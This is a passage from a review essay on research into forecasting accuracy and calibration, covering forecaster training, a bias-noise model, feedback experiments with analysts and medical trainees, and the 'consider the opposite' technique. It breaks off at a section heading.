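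The explanation is that people who made small revisions had better first forecasts, so they had less to correct. Atanasov and colleagues write that training led to smaller revisions, "which in turn boosted accuracy", but their own simulation makes this hard to take literally. It seems more likely that training improved the first forecast, which led to both the smaller revisions and the better scores. If so, the 29% roughly measures how much of the benefit came from a better first forecast.

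Atanasov points out in *How the Best Forecasters Predict Events Such as Election Outcomes*, an article for Scientific American, that the training never told people to make smaller revisions. He credits two of its general lessons, to start from how often similar things have happened and to average conflicting evidence. If two polls show different leaders, for example, most people would believe the one they like and dismiss the other, but the course taught them to average the two. Both lessons should keep a single striking fact from dominating a forecast. The study did not test either one separately, so it is a reasonable guess that they led to the smaller revisions.

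### Bias, information and noise

The most detailed attempt to explain the gain is a statistical model in *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021). The model divides forecast quality into three parts. Bias is error in a consistent direction, information is how much of the relevant evidence a forecaster picks up, and noise is scatter in the forecasts that is unrelated to the outcome.

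They illustrate the three with a game. A researcher tosses a fair coin twice, and a forecaster states the probability that both tosses are heads. The true rate is 25%, so a forecaster who knows nothing else should always say 25%.

Suppose the forecaster sees the first toss. After a tail they say 0%, and after a head they say 50%. Their forecasts vary, but only because the first toss gives them real information about the outcome. A biased forecaster who believes the coin lands heads 60% of the time would say 0% or 60% instead. Those forecasts average 30%, which is too high.

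A noisy forecaster hears the results of two tosses without realising that one is irrelevant to the game. They forecast 100% if both are heads and 0% otherwise. Their forecasts average 25%, so they have no bias. The variance of their forecasts is 0.1875, but only 0.0625 of it moves with the outcome, the same amount as for the unbiased forecaster who saw the first toss. The other 0.125 is noise.

Brier scores, here on the 0-to-1 scale, show what each error costs.

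| Forecaster | Forecasts | Average forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows nothing | 25% | 25% | 0.188 |
| Sees the first toss | 0% or 50% | 25% | 0.125 |
| Sees the first toss, thinks heads are 60% likely | 0% or 60% | 30% | 0.130 |
| Trusts one relevant and one irrelevant toss | 0% or 100% | 25% | 0.250 |

In this game, the bias reduces accuracy very little, but the noise reduces it so much that the forecaster would have done better knowing nothing. Noise can also look like overconfidence. When the noisy forecaster says 100%, two heads come up only half the time.

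For real events, the model imagines a total of all the evidence for and against, Z*, scaled to have a variance of 1. The event happens if Z* is above zero. Each forecaster has their own reading of the evidence, Z, and

bias = average of Z − average of Z*

information = covariance of Z and Z*

noise = variance of Z − covariance of Z and Z*.

The covariance measures how much the two rise and fall together. The forecaster then states the probability Φ(Z / √(1 − information)), where Φ turns a position on a bell curve into a number between 0 and 1.

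Satopää and colleagues applied this to the tournament's yes-or-no questions, using the forecasts that stood 30 days before each question was settled. This fixed interval removes much of the timing problem that critics of the training result have raised, although people still chose which questions to answer. The researchers reworded the questions so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo. Bias here therefore means expecting too much or too little change.

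Among people working alone, trained forecasters' predictions were much less noisy than untrained forecasters' (0.70 against 0.91). Their bias was almost the same (0.45 against 0.46), and their information was identical at 0.34. In the manuscript they submitted to the journal, Satopää and colleagues also estimate how much the change in each of these three components improved the Brier score. The effect of changing one component depends on the other two, so they averaged over every order in which the three could change.

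| Comparison | Gain from less bias | Gain from more information | Gain from less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, people working alone | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Training, people in teams | 0.9% | 1.3% | 9.9% |
| Teamwork, untrained people | 3.8% | 2.0% | 8.2% |
| Teamwork, trained people | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.2% |

Training improved accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise. Only teamwork clearly reduced bias, perhaps because team members were told to challenge one another's reasoning. Superforecasters had little bias, but the evidence that they had less than the comparison groups was weaker.

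The result was a surprise because the team had designed the course to correct biases. Satopää and colleagues suggest that starting from past frequencies steadied people's forecasts. They also think training may have helped people turn a hunch into a number more consistently, for instance by recognising that 95% means odds of 19 to 1 and 90% only 9 to 1. The advice to average several estimates could have helped too. In a companion paper, *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (2021), the same four researchers found that simple averaging of many people's forecasts works almost entirely by reducing noise.

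### How far to trust the model

The model assumes that the hidden quantities follow bell curves and that events are independent. Satopää and colleagues tested both assumptions on simulated data and still recovered roughly the right answers when the assumptions were moderately wrong.

A more important assumption is that expected bias is the same for everyone in a group and on every question. If some people usually expect too much change and others too little, their errors cancel out in the group average, and the model counts the differences between them as noise. The same goes for wishful thinking, which raises forecasts of welcome events and lowers forecasts of unwelcome ones. So the course may have reduced some errors that psychologists would call biases. The result shows only that the course barely altered the overall tendency to expect too much change. It also gives little reason to think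 the course would protect people from an argument that pushes every reader in the same direction.

The model also assumes that forecasters are unaware of their own bias and noise. Without this assumption, a noisy forecaster who had corrected for the noise would look the same as one who had less information and no noise.

The course seems to have done more than make people cautious, though caution may explain some of the drop in noise. Forecasters can appear less noisy merely by making all their forecasts less extreme. By the model's formulas, if the untrained forecasters had moved every forecast a tenth of the way towards 50% on the bell-curve scale, their noise would have fallen from 0.91 to about 0.74, most of the way to the trained group's 0.70. But their information would also have fallen, from 0.34 to about 0.31, and their bias would have grown from 0.46 to about 0.50, because changes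 from the status quo were uncommon and the less extreme forecasts would have overestimated their likelihood even more. The trained group showed neither the loss of information nor the growth in bias.

### Confidence and accuracy

Moore and colleagues examined confidence in 494,552 forecasts from the first three years. They defined confidence as the probability a forecaster gave to the outcome they thought most likely. On average, forecasters were 65.4% confident and right 63.3% of the time.

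| Group | Average confidence | Share correct | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| In teams, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| In teams, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Training roughly halved overconfidence among people working alone. About two thirds of the improvement came from lower confidence and one third from being right more often. Overconfidence could fall even though training hardly reduced bias, because in Satopää and colleagues' model overconfidence can come from noise, as it does for the forecaster who trusts an irrelevant coin toss.

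However, lower average confidence probably explains only a minor part of the gain in Brier scores. If the gap between confidence and accuracy had been the same for every forecast, narrowing it from 4.3 to 2.0 percentage points would have improved the 0-to-2 score by only about 0.003, compared with a reported gain of about 0.04 in year 1. The gap was wider for the most confident forecasts, so the true contribution was larger than 0.003.

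Even the untrained forecasters were unusually well calibrated. Earlier studies had found an average gap of 9 points between confidence and accuracy, and the gap for Tetlock's political experts was 12. Confidence and accuracy also rose together as a question's deadline approached, unlike in Oskamp's experiment with psychologists. Forecasters' self-rated expertise on a question had little to do with how well they did on it.

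Moore and colleagues admit that they can't say why calibration was so good. All forecasters had to give a probability to every possible outcome and could see their Brier scores. The course included a practice test in which people rated their confidence in each answer and then saw how accurate they had been, so some of its effect may have come from feedback.

Training did not correct overconfidence in the most extreme forecasts. Across the tournament, people said they were completely certain in 7.8% of forecasts, and they were right in 84% of those. When they said they were 95% sure, they were right 90% of the time. Both trained and untrained forecasters showed this drop in accuracy, although the course had warned about the risk of extreme forecasts. Moving from 90% to 99% improves a Brier score by about 0.02 if the forecast is right and worsens it by about 0.34 if it is wrong. The worst extreme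 forecasts were made soon after a question opened, when there was the least evidence to justify certainty.

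## Does feedback improve experts' knowledge of their own certainty, or only lower it?

Feedback that compares people's confidence with their accuracy, like the practice test in the Good Judgment Project's course, often reduces overconfidence. People may have learned which of their judgments are less reliable, or they may only have become less confident in all of them.

In *Categorical Confidence*, Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein (1983) suspected that people respond to feedback by mechanically lowering their stated confidence, which helps only if later questions are as hard as earlier ones. On easier questions, this could make them underconfident. Most of the later evidence supports their suspicion, although lower confidence can sometimes be useful in itself.

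### Three kinds of feedback

Outcome feedback tells people the correct answer after they have made a judgment. A doctor who suspects pneumonia, for example, learns from a scan whether the patient has it. Performance feedback summarises many judgments. It might show the same doctor that only half of the patients they thought 80% likely to have pneumonia had it. Environmental feedback teaches people about the subject itself, such as that a high fever makes pneumonia more likely.

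Researchers use these terms differently. Some medical studies use "performance feedback" to mean telling people whether each answer was right, which is outcome feedback by the definition above.

Different types of feedback may have different effects. A single outcome reveals little about anyone's calibration, because a well-calibrated person who says 80% should be wrong one time in five. Performance feedback covers enough judgments to show a pattern, but it doesn't help a doctor tell pneumonia from bronchitis. Environmental feedback can help with that, but it doesn't show doctors how often they are right.

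### What a calibration exercise involves

Hubbard Decision Research sells the course that Kelly and Mandel studied. In its exercises, participants mark statements such as "Mars is farther away from Earth than Venus" as true or false and say how sure they are, from 50% to 100%. They also answer questions about quantities and dates, such as the year of Shakespeare's birth, by giving a range they are 90% sure contains the answer.

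The course then teaches the equivalent bet test, a way to find out how sure someone actually is. Suppose someone says they are 80% sure of an answer. They imagine choosing between two games, each with a $1,000 prize. In Game A, they win if their answer is right. In Game B, they spin a wheel that gives them an 80% chance of winning. If they would rather play Game A, they must be more than 80% sure, so they raise their number. If they would rather spin the wheel, they lower it. They repeat the comparison until they have no preference.

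Experts test each end of a range separately. A 90% range should leave a 5% chance that the answer lies below it and a 5% chance that it lies above, so they should be 95% sure that the answer is above the bottom and 95% sure that it is below the top. For each end, they compare betting on that claim with spinning a wheel that wins 95% of the time. If they prefer the wheel, they move that end outwards.

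Next comes the premortem, a form of considering the opposite, in which participants assume that their answer is wrong, explain why, and adjust it.

Finally, the participants get a score. Someone who is 90% sure of ten statements and 60% sure of another ten should get 9 + 6 = 15 right. If they get only 11, they were overconfident by 4 answers in 20, or 20 percentage points. By the course's standard, people are not yet calibrated if their expected and actual totals differ by more than two. If they give twenty 90% ranges, 18 should contain the answer, and in the course fewer than 14 is taken as a likely sign of overconfidence.

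Such short tests are a poor measure of any one person's calibration. Someone who was perfectly calibrated and 75% sure of all 20 statements would miss the two-answer target about one time in five by chance. Someone whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 70% of the time has a 61% chance of scoring 14 or more. A single short test can therefore lead people to correct an error they do not have or overlook a real one.

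### Why people learn so quickly

The best-known early experiments used much longer tests. In *Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980), people assessed probabilities in 11 sessions of 200 questions each and received detailed feedback after every session. *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (Stone and Opel, 2000) adds that each person received a graph of their own calibration and discussed it with a researcher for five to ten minutes.

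People became better calibrated, but almost all of the improvement came right after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions had the same result. In both experiments, the gains carried over to some other tasks but not all. About a third of the participants seemed to use probabilities well on some tasks before training.

In one session, people could easily learn to say "100%" less often, but they are unlikely to learn to judge the limits of their knowledge on every subject in a general-knowledge quiz. The training also had no effect on discrimination, as one would expect if people had only made a simple adjustment.

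Fischhoff and colleagues looked for a method that would make people think harder about their confidence without hinting that they should lower it. They asked 175 people to answer 50 questions on cards, sort the cards into three to six piles by how sure they felt, and then give each pile a probability. People were still overconfident by 11 to 14 percentage points, much like those who had answered the same questions in the usual way. They claimed to be certain less often than that group, but when they did they were still wrong about one time in five. Paying close attention to their own confidence was evidently not enough. The methods that had worked before all gave people some idea of whether to raise or lower their probabilities.

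### Teaching caution and teaching the subject

Stone and Opel compared performance feedback with environmental feedback on the same task. They showed 100 slides of paintings and sculptures to 84 students with no background in art history. For each slide, the students chose a probability that the work came from the later of two periods, such as the Renaissance rather than the Middle Ages. Half the slides were easy and half were hard.

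The researchers then randomly divided the students into three groups. In the performance feedback group, each student got a graph of their own calibration and a talk of two to five minutes about it, with particular emphasis on avoiding extreme answers. The environmental feedback group heard a 30-minute lecture on the typical features of each period. The third group did an unrelated task. Everyone then judged 100 new slides.

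| Slides and training | Average confidence, before and after | Share correct, before and after | Discrimination, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, performance feedback | 75%, 69% | 56%, 58% | 0.048, 0.039 |
| Hard, lecture | 75%, 90% | 57%, 71% | 0.054, 0.092 |
| Hard, no training | 77%, 77% | 58%, 60% | 0.055, 0.056 |
| Easy, performance feedback | 77%, 72% | 73%, 75% | 0.106, 0.116 |
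| Easy, lecture | 78%, 92% | 74%, 81% | 0.109, 0.141 |
| Easy, no training | 80%, 82% | 75%, 79% | 0.112, 0.135 |

Performance feedback lowered the students' confidence by about six percentage points on the hard slides and four on the easy ones. This removed nearly half of their overconfidence on the hard slides but left them slightly underconfident on the easy ones, where they had shown little overconfidence before. They mostly stopped using 0% and 100%, as the researchers had advised, but became no better at telling the periods apart.

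The lecture helped students tell the periods apart, but their confidence grew at least as fast as their knowledge. On the easy slides their accuracy rose by 7 points and their confidence by 14, so their overconfidence nearly tripled. Stone and Opel think the lecture presented the features of each period so definitely that students expected to get almost everything right. A 1977 experiment by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had the opposite result. People studied samples of European and American handwriting and worked out the differences for themselves. They then classified 71% correctly and were less overconfident than people who had not studied the samples, who classified 51% correctly.

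Most professional education resembles the art lecture. Stone and Opel point out that medical schools teach the signs of each illness but seldom how to turn that knowledge into a probability, and they suggest this partly explains why doctors are often badly calibrated.

Still, the lecture seems to have helped at least as much as performance feedback overall. On the hard slides, the lecture improved the average Brier score (on the 0-to-1 scale) from 0.287 to 0.233, while feedback improved it from 0.293 to 0.259. The difference between these gains could be due to chance. But only the lecture group clearly improved more than the untrained students, though it remained very overconfident.

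Simply telling people how well they discriminate does not seem to help. Stone and Opel describe a 1992 experiment in which Benson and Önkal asked people to forecast football games. Feedback on calibration made people better calibrated, mainly by reducing their overconfidence, but feedback on discrimination did not improve their performance on any measure.

### A commercial course for intelligence analysts

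Students who know nothing about art may respond to feedback differently from professionals who make judgments for a living. Kelly and Mandel tested the Hubbard course on 70 Canadian intelligence analysts, who had worked in intelligence for an average of five years. Nearly three quarters had some training in statistics or probability. The course was online and self-paced, and it included six practice tests with outcome and performance feedback.

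About a week before the course, the analysts answered 20 true-or-false questions about which of two cities had more people. For another 20 cities, they gave ranges that they were meant to be 90% sure contained the population. They answered a similar set after the course, usually within a few days. Kelly and Mandel had matched the two sets using results from an earlier group of people.

The analysts' ranges became much better calibrated after the course. The average improvement was slightly larger than the standard deviation of the improvements (d = 1.05), so if the improvements followed a bell curve, about 85% of the analysts improved. But the ranges were still too narrow. Kelly and Mandel's averages imply that the 90% ranges contained the true figure less than half the time before the course and roughly 64 to 76% of the time after it.

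On the true-or-false questions, the analysts were underconfident before the course, and the course made them more so (d = 0.37). Their accuracy fell from 80% to 76%, a drop that could just barely be due to chance. Since their underconfidence grew while their accuracy fell, their average confidence must have fallen by more than four percentage points.

After the course, the analysts were still overconfident about ranges and had become more underconfident about true-or-false statements. Both errors were large, but they nearly cancel out when the two tasks are averaged. The drop in average overconfidence, from 21 points before the course to 1 point after it, is therefore misleading.

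Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mainly made people less confident. If it had improved analysts' sense of their own knowledge, they should have become surer on the true-or-false questions, where they had been too hesitant, but they became less sure. The researchers had not expected the two tasks to produce opposite errors, and they note that either task alone would have been misleading, because the course would have looked highly effective on the ranges and harmful on the true-or-false questions.

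The course's content makes this explanation more plausible. It dealt far more with overconfidence than with underconfidence, and told participants that if they were like most people, they would be overconfident, especially at first. It also said that most people who try the equivalent bet test prefer the wheel and then fail to widen their ranges enough, so participants should start with extremely wide ranges. The premortem asks only for reasons to doubt an answer.

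The improvement on ranges is also weaker evidence of self-knowledge than its size suggests. Kelly and Mandel measured how far each analyst's hit rate was from 90%, and anyone can raise a hit rate by giving wider ranges. An analyst who answered "between one person and a billion" for every city would have a hit rate of 100%, which is 10 points from the target, while the analysts' average over both tests was 37 points away. A better test would be whether they widened their ranges most for the cities they knew least about.

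Kelly and Mandel's other argument is less convincing. They found that analysts who improved more on one task did not improve more on the other (correlations of −0.06 for calibration and −0.10 for bias), and they take this as evidence against a general gain in self-knowledge. But if the analysts had generally lost confidence, those who widened their ranges most should also have lowered their true-or-false confidence most, and they did not. Perhaps they learned a separate lesson for each kind of question, or perhaps the tests were too short to reveal a link. For someone who gets 80% right on average, luck alone typically changes the score on 20 questions by about 13 percentage points from one test to the next.

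Kelly and Mandel had no control group, so something other than the course could have caused the changes. The analysts might have become more cautious just from taking the test twice. The second set of cities might also have been less familiar to them, which tends to make people less sure, although that set was no harder for the earlier group. Neither seems likely to explain such a large change in the ranges, but either could explain some of the smaller change on the true-or-false questions. The test was also about city populations, so the results may not apply to the analysts' own work.

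### Testing for a general drop in confidence

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) reports a more recent experiment that separated the two explanations more directly. In it, 300 volunteers looked at images of white blood cells and gave the probability that each was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. The volunteers were novices, so the experiment can show what kind of learning is easy but not how specialists would respond.

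The volunteers judged 100 cells and saw the correct answer after each one. For the next 100, they saw the judgment of an AI system that was right about 94% of the time. Finally, they judged new cells with no help. The researchers randomly assigned people to see the AI's judgments in one of three forms. One group saw its original probabilities, which were less confident than its accuracy justified. Another saw those probabilities after the researchers had adjusted them to match its accuracy. The last group saw only "blast" or "non-blast".

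Only the people who saw the hesitant probabilities became better calibrated, with an average calibration error that fell from 0.063 to 0.041. To measure how extreme people's answers were, the researchers used the formula

log(true odds) = α × log(stated odds) + β.

Here β measures a general lean towards one answer, which was small, and α is 1 for someone whose answers are exactly as extreme as they should be. The average α in this group rose from 0.29 before people saw the AI's judgments to 0.55 afterwards. With β at zero, this means a stated 95% (odds of 19 to 1) corresponded to an actual probability of about 70% before and 83% after.

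The same formula can show whether people had learned which cells deserved more confidence. It can reverse the effect of moving all of someone's probabilities towards 50% by a fixed rule, while any improvement from being surer about the right cells will remain. After this correction, all three groups had improved very slightly, and the groups that had seen probabilities improved no more than the group that had not.

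The volunteers had therefore copied the AI's general caution without learning when to be cautious. The researchers had not planned this last comparison and judged it from graphs, but the group that became better calibrated also showed no extra gain on the ordinary measures of accuracy and discrimination.

### Learning the right answer

Doctors often propose outcome feedback as a remedy for diagnostic errors because they seldom find out whether their diagnoses were right. Two Dutch trials with doctors in training had conflicting results.

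Staal, Katarya and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*, randomly assigned 125 medical interns to three groups, and 116 of them finished. The interns diagnosed 20 chest X-rays, choosing from five possible answers. One group received no feedback, another learned whether each diagnosis was right or wrong, and the third also saw the correct diagnosis and an explanation of how to recognise it. All three groups then diagnosed ten more X-rays without feedback.

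| Feedback | Share correct | Average confidence (0–10) | Link between confidence and accuracy (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 5.7 | 0.05 |
| Right or wrong | 65% | 6.4 | 0.12 |
| Right or wrong, with explanation | 68% | 6.4 | 0.19 |

Staal and colleagues report that both kinds of feedback improved calibration. Their measure, R², shows how closely confidence and accuracy rose and fell together, so it would not reveal overconfidence if everyone in a group were 20 points too sure. But the averages also suggest an improvement. If a confidence of 5.7 means 57%, the interns without feedback were about 8 points overconfident, and both groups with feedback were within about 4 points of their actual accuracy.

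Feedback improved the interns' calibration without lowering their confidence. With feedback, they were slightly more confident and much more accurate. Staal and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the interns became better judges of their own certainty or only better at reading X-rays. Feedback did not improve calibration on difficult X-rays, but the test contained only two difficult ones.

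Feedback did some harm in a trial with harder cases. In *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy*, Kuhn, van den Berg and colleagues (2021) gave 69 first-year trainees in general practice 12 written cases and showed half of the trainees the correct diagnosis after each case. The two groups were about equally accurate (43% with feedback, 42% without), and feedback did not significantly improve calibration.

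Kuhn and colleagues found that feedback lowered trainees' confidence mainly in their correct diagnoses. On a nine-point scale, trainees with feedback rated their confidence in correct diagnoses at 5.9, compared with 6.5 for those without. For incorrect diagnoses, the ratings were 5.1 and 5.3. A colleague would need the gap in confidence between correct and incorrect diagnoses to know which ones to question, and feedback shrank it from 1.2 points to 0.8. Kuhn and colleagues made this comparison only after their main analysis had found nothing, so it needs repeating. They suggest that seeing their mistakes made the trainees more cautious about every case.

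The choice of cases probably explains much of the difference between the two trials. The X-rays repeatedly showed the same five conditions, so learning the correct answer for one image taught the interns something about the next. Kuhn and colleagues' 12 cases each had a different diagnosis, so learning that one patient had scarlet fever did not help with the next patient's back pain. The trainees could learn from the feedback only that they were often wrong. Evaluators who review arguments on many subjects are in much the same position.

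Stone and Opel proposed a more general rule, that feedback raises or lowers people's confidence depending on whether they take it as a sign that they are doing well. They cite a 1987 experiment in which Arkes and colleagues gave students five practice questions that looked easy but were hard. Students who saw the answers became slightly underconfident on the next 30 questions, while the others remained overconfident. In a 1997 experiment by Stankov and Crawford, seeing the answers to a vocabulary test made people more overconfident, presumably because they thought they were doing well.

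### Feedback that people can't ignore

Automated feedback, which an organisation would need in order to train thousands of evaluators, has a mixed record. Martin and Mandel (2025), in *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, tested it in two experiments, with 610 and 871 people, using questions about which of two cities was larger. Some people learned only whether each answer was right. Others also received a score for each answer, based partly on their confidence, and learned after each block of questions how over- or underconfident they had been. Neither kind of feedback improved calibration. People who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking were better calibrated overall, but they did not improve more than others.

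Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice had more success in *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*. The 153 business students in their study made 52 forecasts of American college football games over 11 weeks. Less than half an hour of training with the more challenging version of the app modestly reduced overconfidence and improved calibration and accuracy. They call the study exploratory, and it was much smaller than Martin and Mandel's.

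No randomised trial of calibration feedback with practising professionals appears to have come out in 2025 or 2026. Kelly and Mandel's study of analysts therefore remains the most relevant, although it had no control group.

One reason for the mixed results may be that people look at a summary of their errors and carry on as before. Sieck and Arkes (2005), in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, ran three experiments that support this explanation. Participants acted as a lawyer and predicted whether potential jurors would support a terminally ill patient's right to end their own life. They knew five facts about each juror, such as age and how often they attended religious services. In most versions, participants could also click a button to see the prediction of a statistical equation, which had been right for 74% of jurors whose answers were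 not used to build it.

In the first experiment, some people were given the correct answer after each of 120 predictions, but they were about as overconfident as those who received no feedback. In the second, some people saw a bar chart of their average confidence beside the share they had got right, and had to say whether they were overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. This did not help either.

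In the third experiment, Sieck and Arkes made the feedback much harder to ignore. After seeing the chart, people had to enter from memory their average confidence, the share of answers they had got right, which way they should adjust their confidence, and by how much. They could look at the chart again but could not continue until every entry was correct.

| | Ordinary practice | Practice with enhanced feedback |
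|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 74% | 74% |
| Share correct | 64% | 68% |
| Overconfidence (points) | 10 | 6 |
| Share of cases where they looked at the equation | 48% | 68% |

Although overconfidence fell, average confidence was the same in both groups. Sieck and Arkes explain this with a separate check in which people had no equation to consult. In that check, the enhanced feedback lowered confidence from about 75% to 71% and had no clear effect on accuracy. It seems that when the equation was available, people who had become less sure of themselves looked at it more often. Consulting it made their predictions more accurate, and the equation's confident predictions may have restored some of their confidence. The evidence for the initial drop in confidence is fairly thin, because the drop only just reached statistical significance on a one-sided test.

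If this explanation is right, a general drop in confidence can help people when it leads them to consult something more accurate than they are. The participants had not become better at telling when they were right. In both groups, people were only about 5 percentage points more confident when they were right than when they were wrong.

It is also possible to get people to use an aid without lowering their confidence. In the second experiment, Sieck and Arkes asked some participants, every 40 cases, whether they had been right at least half the time when they disagreed with the equation. These participants later looked at the equation in about 44% of cases, compared with 28% for the others, although they were just as overconfident. The question may have worked simply by getting them used to looking at the equation.

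Even people who received the enhanced feedback remained far too confident in their decisions to overrule the equation. At the end of the third experiment, they estimated that they had been right in 54% of those cases, when the actual figure was about 20%.

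## When does considering the opposite help, and when does it backfire?

People learn from feedback how often they are wrong, but not which of their judgments to doubt. To consider the opposite, an evaluator takes one judgment at a time and writes down why it could be wrong, and may find a good reason to doubt it.

In most experiments, considering the opposite has made people less biased. There is much less evidence that it makes them right more often, partly because many of the experiments used questions with no correct answer. It can also make a good judgment worse. In one pair of experiments, people who had to think of ten contrary reasons were more biased than people who had to think of two.

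### Why people miss contrary reasons

Someone asked whether the Sabines lived in ancient India or ancient Rome will probably lean towards one answer almost at once. Reasons for that answer then come to mind more easily than reasons against it. According to Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, people first search their memory until they settle on an answer, and then review the evidence to decide how sure they are. If the review turns up mostly supporting evidence, they will be too sure.

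This explanation is easy to test. If it is correct, asking people for reasons they are right should not change their confidence, because they have already thought of some, while asking for reasons they are wrong should lower it by bringing up evidence they would have skipped.

### Listing reasons for and against

In their first experiment, Koriat and colleagues gave 73 paid volunteers ten two-choice general-knowledge questions and asked how sure they were of each choice. The volunteers then answered ten more questions of about the same difficulty. This time they first wrote down every reason they could think of for and against each answer and rated the strength of each reason, which took about three minutes per question. The results cover the 68 people who used the probability scale properly.

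| | Ordinary questions | After listing reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Share correct | 62.9% | 66.9% |
| Average confidence | 72.0% | 69.7% |
| Overconfidence (points) | 9.1 | 2.8 |
| Calibration error | 0.022 | 0.005 |
| Discrimination | 0.009 | 0.018 |
| Brier score (0–1) | 0.246 | 0.209 |

Most of the remaining overconfidence was in answers people gave with at least 90% confidence. Calibration improved about as much as it did in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's long feedback programme, although these volunteers received no feedback.

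The Brier score improved by 0.037. Better calibration accounts for a little under half of this, more correct answers for about a third, and better discrimination for the rest. Only the improvement in calibration was statistically significant on its own, and the other two gains could be due to chance. The experiment is therefore good evidence that listing reasons improves calibration, but only weak evidence that it helps people find the right answer.

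Everyone listed reasons in the second half, so practice could have caused the improvement. In a second experiment, 200 new volunteers first answered 30 questions in the ordinary way. Calibration did not improve over three successive sets of ordinary questions, so practice is an unlikely explanation. For the next 30 questions, the volunteers chose an answer and then wrote one reason supporting it, one reason against it, or one of each.

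| Reasons requested | Share correct, before and after | Overconfidence (points), before and after | Calibration error, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supporting | 62.4%, 62.2% | 9.8, 9.4 | 0.020, 0.018 |
| One contrary | 63.8%, 65.3% | 7.4, 5.2 | 0.015, 0.009 |
| One of each | 64.5%, 64.6% | 6.7, 5.7 | 0.012, 0.006 |

Giving a supporting reason made almost no difference, as the explanation predicts. Giving a contrary reason reduced calibration error, the only statistically significant change in the experiment. The effect was much smaller than in the first experiment, perhaps because giving one reason takes far less thought than giving a full list.

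Koriat and colleagues were surprised that asking for one supporting and one contrary reason did not clearly help. They noticed that people in this group often wrote a contrary reason that only qualified the supporting one, and they suggest that a single supporting reason may be enough to restore the usual bias. Another 44 people, who wrote a reason for each answer before choosing, did not improve either. But calibration error fell by the same amount, 0.006, in the group that wrote one reason of each kind and the group that wrote only a contrary one, so the evidence that a supporting reason makes the method less effective is weak.

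Contrary reasons were also hard to produce. Eleven of the 66 people who had to write them wrote only or mostly supporting reasons. The researchers left these eleven out of the table, but the improvement in calibration was still significant with them included.

The written reasons from the first experiment point to a more serious limitation. People's confidence in their chosen answer correlated with how strong they thought their first reason for it was (0.66), but not with the strength of their first reason against it (−0.02). Koriat and colleagues infer that looking for contrary reasons made people less confident overall, but that people still used the supporting evidence to decide which answers deserved more confidence.

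This looks a lot like the general drop in confidence that calibration courses produce. Three years later Fischhoff and colleagues, a group that included two of the same researchers, suggested that asking for contrary reasons may work partly because people take the request as a hint to lower their stated confidence.

Asking people what they don't know may do better on this point. Walters, Fernbach and colleagues (2015) argue in *Known Unknowns* that people are overconfident partly because they overlook missing information, as well as evidence against their answer. Asking people to list the missing information that would help them answer reduced overconfidence more than asking them to consider the alternative, and it lowered confidence mainly on subjects where they had been overconfident. A reviewer could apply this by listing the unchecked steps of an argument.

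### Judging evidence on a disputed subject

Evaluators can also be biased when judging the quality of evidence. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) tested this in *Considering the Opposite* with students who supported or opposed the death penalty. The students read about two invented studies, one suggesting that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. People in this situation usually find the study they agree with more convincing and hold their original view more strongly afterwards.

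The researchers told some students to be as objective and unbiased as possible, like a judge or juror, but these students were as biased as those who had no special instructions. Others had to ask themselves at each step whether they would have rated the study the same way if it had reached the opposite result, and this largely removed the bias. The prompt also worked better than an appeal to fairness in a second experiment, on how people test their impressions of someone's personality.

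Telling people to consider the opposite probably works better than telling them to be fair because it gives them something to do, whereas people told to be fair believe they already are. A reviewer assessing a technical argument could imagine that the same experiment had produced the opposite result and ask whether its method would still seem sound. However, the experiment that tested these instructions used invented studies of the death penalty, so it could measure only whether students judged the studies by the same standard, not whether they reached the right conclusion.

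Considering an alternative can help even if it is not the exact opposite. Explaining why an event might turn out a certain way tends to make people think that outcome more likely. In three experiments in 1995, Hirt and Markman found that this effect shrank when people also explained a second outcome, even one that was not the opposite of the first, as long as it seemed plausible to them.

Most real questions have more than two possible answers, so it matters which alternative an evaluator considers. A doctor who suspects pneumonia will probably learn more from considering heart failure than from considering "not pneumonia", and a reviewer gains little from inventing an objection they find absurd.

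### Averaging a first and a second estimate

Evaluators can think of reasons their first estimate might be wrong, use them to make a second estimate, and then average the two. If an event happened in 1800 and someone guesses 1760 and then 1820, the average is 1790, which is closer than either guess. If they guess 1760 and then 1780, the average is 1770, which is closer than the first guess but farther off than the second.

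How much averaging helps depends on how different the errors are. Suppose both estimates have errors of the same typical size, with a variance of σ², a correlation of r, and no bias. The average squared error of the combined estimate is then

σ²(1 + r) / 2.

If the errors in the two estimates have a correlation of 0.9, averaging reduces the squared error by only 5%. At a correlation of 0.5, it reduces it by 25%. Averaging does not reduce a bias that both estimates share. Considering the opposite is meant here to lower the correlation by making the second estimate rely on different assumptions.

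In 2009 Herzog and Hertwig tested considering the opposite with 101 students who estimated the dates of historical events. They asked half of the students to assume that their first estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, decide whether it was more likely too early or too late, and guess again. The average of these students' two guesses was about 4% more accurate than their first guess. Students who guessed again without these instructions gained almost nothing from averaging. Averaging a student's first guess with another person's guess helped roughly twice as much as considering the opposite.

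In 2013 White and Antonakis disputed the comparison. Many students who guessed again without the prompt had repeated their first answer, which made their typical gain look like zero. When White and Antonakis reanalysed the same data with measures that did not depend on these repeated answers, both groups had improved equally. Averaging two of one's own estimates therefore seems to help a little, but it is unclear whether thinking of contrary reasons adds anything.

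### Car experts and public managers

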